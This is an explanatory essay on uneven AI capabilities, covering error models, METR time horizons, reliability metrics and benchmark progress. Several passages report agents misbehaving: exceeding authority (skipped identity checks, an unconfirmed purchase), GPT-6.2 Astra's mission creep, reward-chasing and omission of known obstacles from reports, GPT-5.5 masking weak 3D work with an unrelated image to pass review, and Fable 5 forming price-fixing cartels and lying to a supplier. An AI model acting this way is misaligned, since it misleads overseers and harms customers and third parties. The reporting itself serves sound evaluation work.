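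error = (distance to the point on the left × distance to the point on the right) / length of the gap

The error is zero at each known point and largest in the middle of the gap between two known points. It averages one-sixth of the gap's length, so it is larger in longer gaps.

Gans compares the line of tasks to a bridge in which the known points are pylons. Suppose 2-metre spans alternate with 8-metre ones. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the span beneath them averages 6.8 metres over the walk. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If the points are scattered completely at random, the gap around a randomly chosen task is on average twice as long as the average gap. A benchmark with one question per gap would then show half the error that users encounter.

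The user in the model gains 1 − error/q from each answer, where 1 is the value of a perfect answer and q is the error at which using the AI is no better than doing without it. q is small when the stakes are high or answers are hard to check. A user who cannot see the error on each task must accept all of the AI's answers or none, and should accept them only if the average error is at most q. A user who can see it accepts only the answers with error below q. The table gives the average gain per task for each user, calculated from Gans's formulas for randomly scattered points.

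| Tolerable error q as a multiple of the average error | Gain without seeing the error on each task | Gain when the user sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (declines the AI) | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 (breaks even) | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The AI is identical in both columns. In the middle row, a user who knows where it fails gives it roughly 61% of the tasks and gets about a third of the value a perfect AI would provide, while a user who doesn't know gets no value from it. Unpredictable unevenness loses more value than known unevenness because the uninformed user must either decline every answer, including the good ones, or accept the bad ones too. The loss almost disappears once errors are small compared with what the user can tolerate, so it is largest for serious work at which the AI is only moderately reliable.

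Accepting every answer without checking it is close to letting the AI work alone, while a user who knows the AI's weak points still needs someone to do the tasks it should not. Two jagged-capability worlds could therefore have the same AI and very different economies, depending on how well people know those weak points. People who know them well would safely hand over a great deal of work, while people who don't would refuse useful help or suffer unexpected failures.

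If developers double the number of pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but a walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones. Gans concludes that relative unevenness persists as systems scale, which may help to explain why surprising failures continue while benchmark scores improve. However, each doubling of the known points also halves the average error, so enough doublings would bring it below any fixed tolerance. Because the result assumes that new points land at random, it offers little guidance on how real systems will develop.

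Developers could instead aim at the worst gaps. In the model, the benefit of splitting a gap in half grows with the square of its length, so a new pylon in the middle of an 8-metre span reduces the average error 16 times as much as one in a 2-metre span. Both would raise the score equally on a benchmark with one question per gap. Gans sees an incentive problem here, because developers who work towards such a benchmark gain nothing extra by fixing the failures that hurt users most.

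These results are theoretical, and Gans does not estimate the size of the gaps in any real system. Real tasks also differ in far more than one way. The fully informed user is an ideal, since people have to rely on imperfect signs such as a model's stated confidence. Some signs, such as the coherence of the wrong answers in the Boston Consulting Group experiment, may be worse than none. Gans's model also assumes the gaps exist without explaining them. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026), which cites Gans, notes that researchers rarely know what intermediate results a task requires or whether a large system computes them, and that without this knowledge "jagged" is only a description.

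Users can learn where a system is reliable by trying it and checking the results. Gans shows that this is slow when tasks vary in many ways or when success at one task indicates little about the next. Users can also stop learning too early. Once they have learned not to give the AI a certain kind of task, they no longer see how it does there, so they may not notice if a new version fixes the weakness.

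## Reliability on long and open-ended tasks

Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose a payroll agent must take 100 steps in a row and has a 99% chance of getting each one right, independent of the others. Its chance of getting all 100 right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To finish 99% of such jobs without a mistake, it would have to cut its error rate per step from 1% to about 0.01%.

This arithmetic assumes that a single error ruins the job, which is often false. A programmer makes many mistakes and still delivers working software, because many of them produce an error message and she can correct them. An agent corrects mistakes the same way when it runs a test, reads the result and tries again. The table shows how much this helps the payroll agent, assuming that it repeats each step until it notices no error and never rejects a correct step.

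| Share of errors the agent notices and can undo | Chance of finishing 100 steps with no lasting error |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

The agent repeats at most about one step in 100, which adds little work. But it has to be able to undo an error as well as notice it. It can safely rerun a failed test, but it may not be able to recover a salary sent to the wrong account. If it notices 90% of its errors and can undo only half of those, it repairs 45% of them and finishes with no unrepaired errors 57% of the time.

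Errors are also much easier to notice in some kinds of work than in others. A failed test can reveal a bug in code, but no error message appears when a plan for a new branch office depends on a mistaken assumption. An agent's own checks may repeat its mistake. If it misreads an instruction early in a task and checks its later work against that misreading, the work will look correct. In the AI Village sale, Gemini noticed a problem but blamed the software for its own failed clicks.

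### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Some tasks are harder for an agent than others, and an average success rate hides the difference. Testers can reveal it by running the same task several times. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then over k runs:

- the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which researchers call pass@k
- the chance that every run succeeds is pᵏ, which they call pass^k

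The first measure suits work where someone can easily recognise a good result, such as searching for a proof, because seven failed attempts do no harm if the eighth is valid. An employer who wants to leave an agent alone with customers needs the second. The table gives both measures for three imaginary agents, each with an average success rate of 90%.

| Where the failures fall | At least one success in 8 runs | 8 successes in 8 runs |
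|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | Almost 100% | 43% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed 80% of the time | Almost 100% | 58% |
| Nine tasks in ten always succeed, one in ten never does | 90% | 90% |

An employer who knew which tasks the last agent always fails could safely give it all the others, but no task would be safe to give the first agent.

Real agents seem to fall somewhere in between. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do, runs models repeatedly on the same software tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of these runs, which found that all the runs of a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. So failures are concentrated in particular tasks. This is encouraging because people could in principle learn which tasks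 to keep for themselves. In the other 17% of cases, the same model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed at the same task.

### Time horizons and Ord's model

METR is best known for a measure called the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Length means the time a skilled person needs, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that the organisation updates as it tests new models, gives horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%. To calculate them, METR times or estimates how long people take over each task, has the model attempt it, and fits a curve to the results:

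success rate = 1 / [1 + (t / h)^β]

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. The success rate then halves every time the task grows by h:

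success rate = (1/2)^(t / h)

This is the same arithmetic as for chained steps, with minutes in place of steps. Ord argued that a constant failure rate, if it explained the results, would suggest that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. It would also let anyone calculate the horizons for 90% or 99% success from the 50% horizon alone. He presented the evidence as only suggestive and did not claim that the rate was exactly constant.

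Ord's formula can be far off, as it was for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 289 minutes on its older set of tasks. The formula puts the 80% horizon at 0.322 times that, or about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. The formula was closer for OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on the older set, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes for that model.

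Between the two models, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon grew by two minutes. Some of this could be due to chance, because the estimates are rough. When it introduced a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) acknowledged that the upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval was 4.4 times the estimate.

An employer would want a success rate of at least 99% before letting an agent run payroll unsupervised. The next table extends three curves to that level for Opus 4.5. The constant-rate curve uses only the 50% horizon, and the other two pass through both of METR's estimates. The Weibull curve, which engineers use to model the lifetimes of machine parts, allows the failure rate to rise or fall over time.

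| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's type of curve | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 7 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

The 99% horizon could be four minutes or a few seconds, depending on which formula is used, and the data barely constrain that choice. Even the two curves that agree at 50% and 80% differ by a factor of almost three at 99%. None of these figures is usable, and more careful curve-fitting wouldn't help much. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at more than 99% of some kind of task, a tester would have to see it complete about 300 independent tasks of that kind without failure, and METR's newer set has only 228 tasks of all lengths.

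Even the 80% horizon is less reliable than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for those 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes as task length rises from 2 minutes to 30. So a slight change in a model's success rate can move its horizon by many minutes within that range, which includes Opus 4.5's 27 minutes. For the same reason, raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

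### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

By 2026 Ord had changed his mind about the constant rate. Other researchers had fitted Weibull curves to the results and found that success rates fell more slowly on long tasks than a constant rate would predict. In a passage that Zhao quotes, Ord concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". A hazard rate is the chance that an agent that hasn't failed yet will fail in the next minute. If it declines, an agent that has got through the first hour of a job is safer to leave unattended than one that has just started.

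Zhao objects that a horizon curve cannot show this, because it compares different tasks, not different moments in the same task. An agent might have a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 1,000 minutes on the other half. Its failure rate would be constant within each task. Yet its average success would drop from 100% to 75% as task length rose from zero to 10 minutes, and only from 47% to 44% as it rose from 100 to 200 minutes. By then the agent would fail nearly all the harder tasks, so the average would depend on the easier ones. The resulting curve would look just like that of an agent that becomes less likely to fail as it works.

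Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, completing a task four times in a row is as hard as completing one four times as long. This is true even when tasks vary in difficulty, as long as the mix is the same at every length. The horizon for four successes in a row should therefore be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. In METR's data it is shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4, according to another study that Zhao cites.

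Zhao's own estimates for five leading models on METR's older tasks also count against a falling failure rate, and suggest that the risk of failure may even rise as a task goes on. These estimates depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm, such as that no fault in shared equipment made several runs fail together. On the newer tasks, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao also points out that the same pattern would appear if human time were only a loose measure of difficulty. A direct test would need the same task at several lengths, which METR's data do not include. Until someone runs such a test on the work in question, an hour without errors at the start of a task is not a good reason to stop monitoring an agent.

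### Newer horizons and ordinary work

Time horizons have grown much longer since Opus 4.5. In April, Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours at 50% success, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had too few failures to locate its limit. The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain. METR noted in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

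In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now has a horizon of about a working week. That figure is third-hand but useful for illustration. If the week is 40 hours, Ord's formula gives an 80% horizon of nearly 13 hours and a 99% horizon of 35 minutes. If success falls off with length as it did for Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon would be less than four hours and the 99% horizon about one minute. So even a model with a very long 50% horizon may still need its short jobs checked.

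The update also added much longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes two. In one, models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers to use, and the staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

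METR's original tasks were unlike most office work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR had acknowledged: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely limited, and mistakes have serious consequences in very few tasks. The last difference matters most for unattended use. An agent can retry freely when mistakes do little damage, so its benchmark score reflects much of the benefit of retrying and little of the harm from errors it can't undo.

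Companies have begun to publish results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates how often agents complete the company's research tasks without help. In October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success rates varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

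In these results, success also falls more slowly as tasks get longer than a constant failure rate predicts. At a constant failure rate, agents that complete 46% of tasks of one length would complete about 21% of tasks twice as long, but OpenAI's agents completed 35%. The same pattern means that success rises slowly as tasks get shorter, so agents reach high success rates only on very short tasks.

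In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates from the companies' data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He estimates that horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. That figure is at least plausible, because a METR-style curve through OpenAI's two October results, placed at three and six hours, reaches 80% at about 17 minutes, although this extrapolates a long way from only two points.

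Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist might need as little as a tenth of that, as Naam grants. Even after a tenfold correction, the benchmark horizons would still be three or four times too long. Success on a company's own tasks also doesn't always mean that the work is sound. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct.

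### Measuring reliability directly

Besides average performance, engineers in aviation, nuclear power and car-making consider whether a system behaves the same way each time, how it copes with faults, whether its failures are foreseeable, and how bad they can be. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, 2026) turns these four questions into twelve metrics for AI agents.

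| Aspect of reliability | What the metrics record |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in their results, in the kinds of action taken, in the order of the actions, and in cost |
| Robustness | How well success holds up when tools fail, when data formats change, and when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a combined score for both |
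| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm the violations do |

The metrics are designed to be independent of the average success rate. Consistency of results, for example, is measured by taking the share of successful runs p for each task, calculating (2p − 1)², and averaging over the tasks. Suppose an airline's agent receives the same refund request five times. It scores 1 if it approves the refund every time or refuses it every time, 0.36 if it approves it four times, and 0.04 if it approves it three times. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the metric is useful only alongside a success rate.

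Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and combine several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent after it finished how confident it was. A language model then checked the records for rule violations.

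Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, while success rates rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended. Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates noticeably better, and the newest models broke rules much less often. Most models already coped well with failed tools and changed formats, but many of them did worse when someone merely reworded the request. The latest models handled rewording modestly better.

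Consistency improved little. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs. On GAIA, agents also remained poor at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest models were worse at this than older ones.

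That weakness matters a great deal when agents work unattended. An agent might assign 70% confidence to every task and be right 70% of the time. Its confidence would be accurate on average but useless for deciding which results a person should check. If it could reliably rank its results by how likely they were to be right, a firm could accept the top half and send the rest to staff, even if the percentages were wrong.

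Two benchmarks, including only 26 customer-service tasks, are a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general. The researchers used one harness for each benchmark, and a better harness might have made the same models more reliable. They also relied on a language model, which can make mistakes, to judge safety. On the other hand, they set most models to vary their output as little as possible, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than the results suggest. They also did not test deliberate attacks. The study supports the claim that reliability lagged behind success rates up to mid-2026, but it can't show that this will continue.

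### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

If models keep improving, separate work on reliability may become unnecessary, because an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim complete confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for perfect accuracy, but they say current models are far from it on realistic tasks and expect this to continue because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. When accuracy is imperfect, two agents with the same success rate may differ in that one fails at a fixed set of tasks while the other fails unpredictably, and only the first is easy to work around.

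The point about harder benchmarks is weaker than the rest of the reply. New benchmarks do not make payroll harder, so an agent could approach perfect accuracy on payroll while still failing at the latest benchmark. Its consistency would then have to improve too, because an agent that gets 99.9% of payslips right will get eight in a row right at least 99.2% of the time, however its failures are distributed. The objection is therefore largely correct for fixed, well-defined jobs, and agents may take over such jobs one after another.

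But a very high success rate doesn't limit how bad the remaining failures can be. At 99.9%, a firm that issues 10,000 payslips a month still gets about ten wrong. Errors of a few cents would be a nuisance, but paying a million dollars to a stranger could close the firm. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would get a good average.

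### Completing a task by exceeding authority

An agent can also complete a task by doing something that nobody authorised. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes a customer's booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has offered a booking reference. The caller is the customer, so no harm follows, and a test of only the final booking would count as a success. But someone who guessed a booking reference could exploit the same shortcut. The researchers also mention a real case in which OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without obtaining the required confirmation.

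An agent that fails to complete a task usually leaves evidence, such as an unpaid invoice or a program that doesn't run, and someone can try again or take over. If it completes the task by exceeding its authority, the result looks correct. Finding the violation requires a record of what the agent did and a clear statement of what it was allowed to do. Such a statement is hard to write for open-ended tasks, because the person who assigns the task cannot foresee every way the agent might complete it.

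More capability reduces the first kind of failure but may not reduce the second. It is useful for an agent to keep trying after an error caused by a slow connection, but dangerous if the error occurred because the agent lacks permission. A more capable agent can think of more ways around either obstacle, and whether it uses them depends on how well it understands and respects the limits it was given.

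The evidence on newer models is mixed. On τ-bench, each company's most capable model broke the fewest rules, and serious violations were rare. But the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, and many of those are probably mistakes in arithmetic or in applying policy that a more capable model would avoid. The benchmark also spells out its rules, so it is a better test of obedience to written limits than of judgement about unwritten ones.

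OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has a worse reputation for respecting unwritten limits. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the AI commentator thezvi says he thinks it can solve extremely hard problems but is surprisingly bad at working out what the user wanted. He describes frequent "mission creep", in which the model goes beyond its assignment, and a tendency to pursue whatever an automatic grader would reward. These are his impressions and a collection of users' reactions, so they provide no rate to compare with the τ-bench results.

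OpenAI ran safety tests of whether GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol behave as intended. According to the company's report, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most of these tests, but they were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when they reported on their work. A supervisor who reads only an agent's report may therefore approve work that the agent had reason to doubt.

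## Which weaknesses have closed and which have lasted

A jagged-capability world exists only if some weaknesses persist, so the history of particular weaknesses is a fairly direct test of the scenario. A weakness is closed if the best systems now match people at the task, closing if the gap has shrunk a lot within about a year, and lasting if it appears in successive generations of models. Many weaknesses are hard to classify because only one result has been published for them.

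### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched the set in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the test saturated, meaning it is now too easy to measure further progress.

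The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the new version has 43 problems in Tier 4. Faulty questions may explain some of the early failures, but not many. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and the best system failed all of them, its 5% score would mean it solved only about 9% of the sound problems. This weakness has closed for hard problems with a checkable answer.

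ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best AI score of 0.50% in March 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

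The September figure is for a standard harness that favours no company. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a game. The lower figure is better for comparing models, while the higher one is closer to what a customer can get from a complete system, if those features also help outside these games. The best systems scored almost nothing six months earlier, so the weakness is closing even by the lower figure, and it has closed by the higher one.

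### How better pictures opened up other work

The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "reverse salient" for the one lagging component that holds back a whole technical system. *The Shape of AI*, a late 2025 post in Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, applies the idea to image generation. For more than a year, language models had been able to condense a long source into a good outline, but their slides were dull because they had to build each one by writing code.

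Google's Nano Banana Pro then combined a strong image model with a language model that directed it and looked up facts. Google's NotebookLM application could now draw each slide as a single picture in almost any style, with coherent text and no major misspellings. The pictures were still imperfect, and users could not edit them. Even so, better image generation had made years of progress in reading and summarising much more useful.

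Forecasting from a list of weaknesses is risky because fixing one may let AI do several new kinds of work, while fixing another may change little if something else is also in the way. In a project Mollick describes, GPT-4.1 took two days to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which are very thorough summaries of medical evidence. People would have needed about 12 work-years. The system was more accurate than human reviewers, but the process still needed a person because the system could not email researchers to ask for unpublished data.

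### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on work that people have already been paid to do. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork, including animated advertisements, floor plans and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, human evaluators compare each AI result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

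The best agent passed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a pass rate of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By 10 November, its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 41.3%, according to the Dutch news report *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3%, and GPT-6 Astra was third with 20.8%.

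That is about four doublings in a little over a year. The Center for AI Safety suggested that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. As Welingelichte Kringen points out, this is a forecast, and a percentage cannot keep doubling. One more doubling would take the score to 83%, and a second would exceed 100%.

Part of the rise comes from better harnesses, so it measures whole systems, not just models. At launch, agents had a budget of $30 per project. By July they worked on a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, for up to 24 hours, with a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. A second agent also reviewed each result as a demanding client would, and the first kept revising until the reviewer approved the work or the budget ran out. But the November table also lists Fable 5.1 at 17.9%, and the jump from there to 41.3% is hard to attribute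 to the harness unless the budget changed again.

The July results are also unusually direct evidence of jaggedness. On METR's software tasks, agents succeed less often as the tasks take humans longer, but here success did not decline. Agents finished in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, yet they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

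Even at 41.3%, a client would have to inspect every result, and AI could not yet do the inspecting. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older models, where it matched the human verdicts. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers had passed 6.25%. In one project, a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that did not come from the 3D model. Image generators were good by then, and the picture helped to hide how poor the 3D work was. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry, and agents are still poor at operating such software.

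The index leaves out physical work, conversations with clients and projects whose results take months to judge, so 41.3% is not a share of all remote work. Each project also comes with all the necessary files and a written brief, so someone else has already found out what the client wants, which is often the most open-ended part of the job. The gap in well-specified projects is closing quickly, but the index cannot show whether the gap in open-ended work is closing too.

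### Office work on a computer

OSWorld 2.0 consists of 108 tasks in ordinary desktop and web programs, such as submitting an expense claim or filling in a form for a student visa. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. An agent must pass all of them to complete a task, but it receives a partial score for those it passes.

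In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had the best completion rate, 20.6%. In November *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which helped build the test, listed Claude Opus 5 at 44.33%. It also lists another run of Opus 5 at the same effort setting with 31.43%, and gives no reason for the difference. Steel.dev, which collects results from several sources, warns that newer releases of the benchmark changed both tasks and grading. By either figure, the best completion rate rose by at least half within five months, so this weakness is closing as well.

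Results look very different depending on whether partial credit counts. The table also includes a result from Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026), for a Google benchmark of 30 programming tasks. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming a finished task earns full credit.

| Test and model | Tasks finished | Average credit | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
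| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5, best run | 44.3% | 77.7% | 60% |
| Android benchmark, GPT-6 Astra | 28.0% | 82.2% | 75% |

GPT-6 Astra looks nearly ready for Android programming when scored with partial credit and unfit for it when scored with full credit. Partial credit shows progress earlier and more smoothly, and a person who knows what is missing may be able to finish the job in minutes. Full credit is the right measure for work nobody will check. For example, a visa form with 60% of the entries correct is no use to a student who believes it is complete. But full credit can be too harsh, since an agent that misses one trivial checkpoint fails the whole task.

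The failures are concentrated in particular tasks, as they were in METR's repeated runs. If Opus 5 passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with a probability of 77.7%, it would finish about one task in a thousand, but it finished 44% of tasks. Snorkel AI reports that leading agents complete almost none of the longest tasks and lose track of changes they cannot see on the screen, so they repeat earlier work or follow outdated plans. Snorkel does not say whether this is true of the newest models.

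### Running a business

Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office, arguing that a shop is a useful test because the business is simple but the work is ongoing. Some early trials went badly. In one described by Futurism, an agent ran a vending kiosk in a newspaper's offices while another acted as chief executive. Starting with $1,000, the shopkeeping agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the business was soon ruined.

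Most later evidence comes from simulations. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a vending business for a simulated year and must handle stock, prices, late deliveries, dishonest suppliers and refund demands. According to Epoch AI, its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs, which created the test, has estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000.

In August, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) covered a competitive version in which Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Rivals on the same street push prices down, so this should not be read as 18% of a good result. The models could email one another and soon tried to coordinate. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it.

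Other models also made money by means that a real owner could not accept. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations. In Vending-Bench, it falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. Agents have become much better at keeping a business going for a simulated year, but if part of the money comes from breaking the law, a higher final balance is poor evidence that anyone could leave them in charge of a real business.

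### Clocks, fingers and robots

Some weaknesses on simple tasks have lasted. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reports that the best model read analogue clocks with 50.1% accuracy, compared with 90.1% for people. R&D World contrasts this with a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The clock result predates Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, so it may be out of date. In August, though, AGI Friday's *Fable Falls On Its Face* reported that Claude Fable still could not count fingers. That is one blogger's observation, but GPT-5 also scored zero for visual reasoning in the 2025 AGI profile.

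Many models also failed the question about walking or driving 50 metres. R&D World reports that the company Opper put a version with a car wash to 53 models, and 42 of them recommended walking. Each model answered only once, so a few of the 42 might have done better on another attempt.

Physical skill may be starting to improve. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 controls robots substantially better than earlier Claude models, even in tasks it never trained for. It also beat most systems built specifically for robots on a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot. These are Anthropic's own results. The demonstrations include unscrewing a bottle cap and solving a puzzle cube, which is still far from the construction and repair work that Moravec expected humans to keep doing.

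### Research and judgement

The AI Index shows that models are much better at answering scientific questions than at doing science. Models scored 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 81.2% for human experts. On PaperArena, which is closer to research work, the best system scored 38.8% and people with doctorates scored 83.5%. The best systems scored below 20% on a test of replicating astrophysics papers.

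Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on complete research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result. Two case studies are too few to establish a failure rate, and people who have already answered a question may judge other answers harshly. Still, the results fit a pattern in which agents can carry out each step of a study without producing one that experts would accept.

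Newer models draw similar complaints about judgement. In one of Anthropic's safety exercises, 13 of 16 participants in a biology scenario said that they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without Claude Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. But Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" (quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of a small variation on existing work. Anthropic wrote that previous models had the same problem, so poor judgement about novelty is one of the better-supported candidates for a lasting weakness.

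Bad judgement can also look like a completed job. A developer told Willison (2026) that his team had asked GPT-6 Astra to apply the fixes from a security review, and that everything then stopped working because the model had switched off all the insecure features to make them secure.

Writers disagree about whether AI's judgement is improving. *Infinite midwit*, an April 2026 essay in Experimental History, argues that AI's gap in subjective judgement is as large as it was in 2022. The essay relies on its author's experience as a writer and offers no measurement. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, by wenbo-io, cites an Anthropic study in which evaluators preferred a Mythos model's proposed next research step to the human researcher's in 60% of cases, up from 50% for Opus 4.7. Choosing a good next step is a much smaller task than choosing a good project, so both observations could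 be true.

More time and a better harness can fix some faults that look like poor judgement. In June, Future of Being Human's *A quick update on using Claude Fable 5 for research* described a paper that Fable 5 had written from a single instruction, which was coherent but relied on secondary sources. With a coding harness, some critical reviews and nearly 15 hours, the model used more than 80 agents, checked over 120 primary sources, and chose to spend almost half of its effort on verification. This suggests that the earlier reliance on secondary sources was at least partly due to too little effort.

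### Mollick's trial of Claude Fable 5.2

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes giving Anthropic's newest model a series of difficult jobs before its public launch in November. He wanted to know whether it was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and his answer was "almost". This definition of AGI leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, since computer tasks are only part of them.

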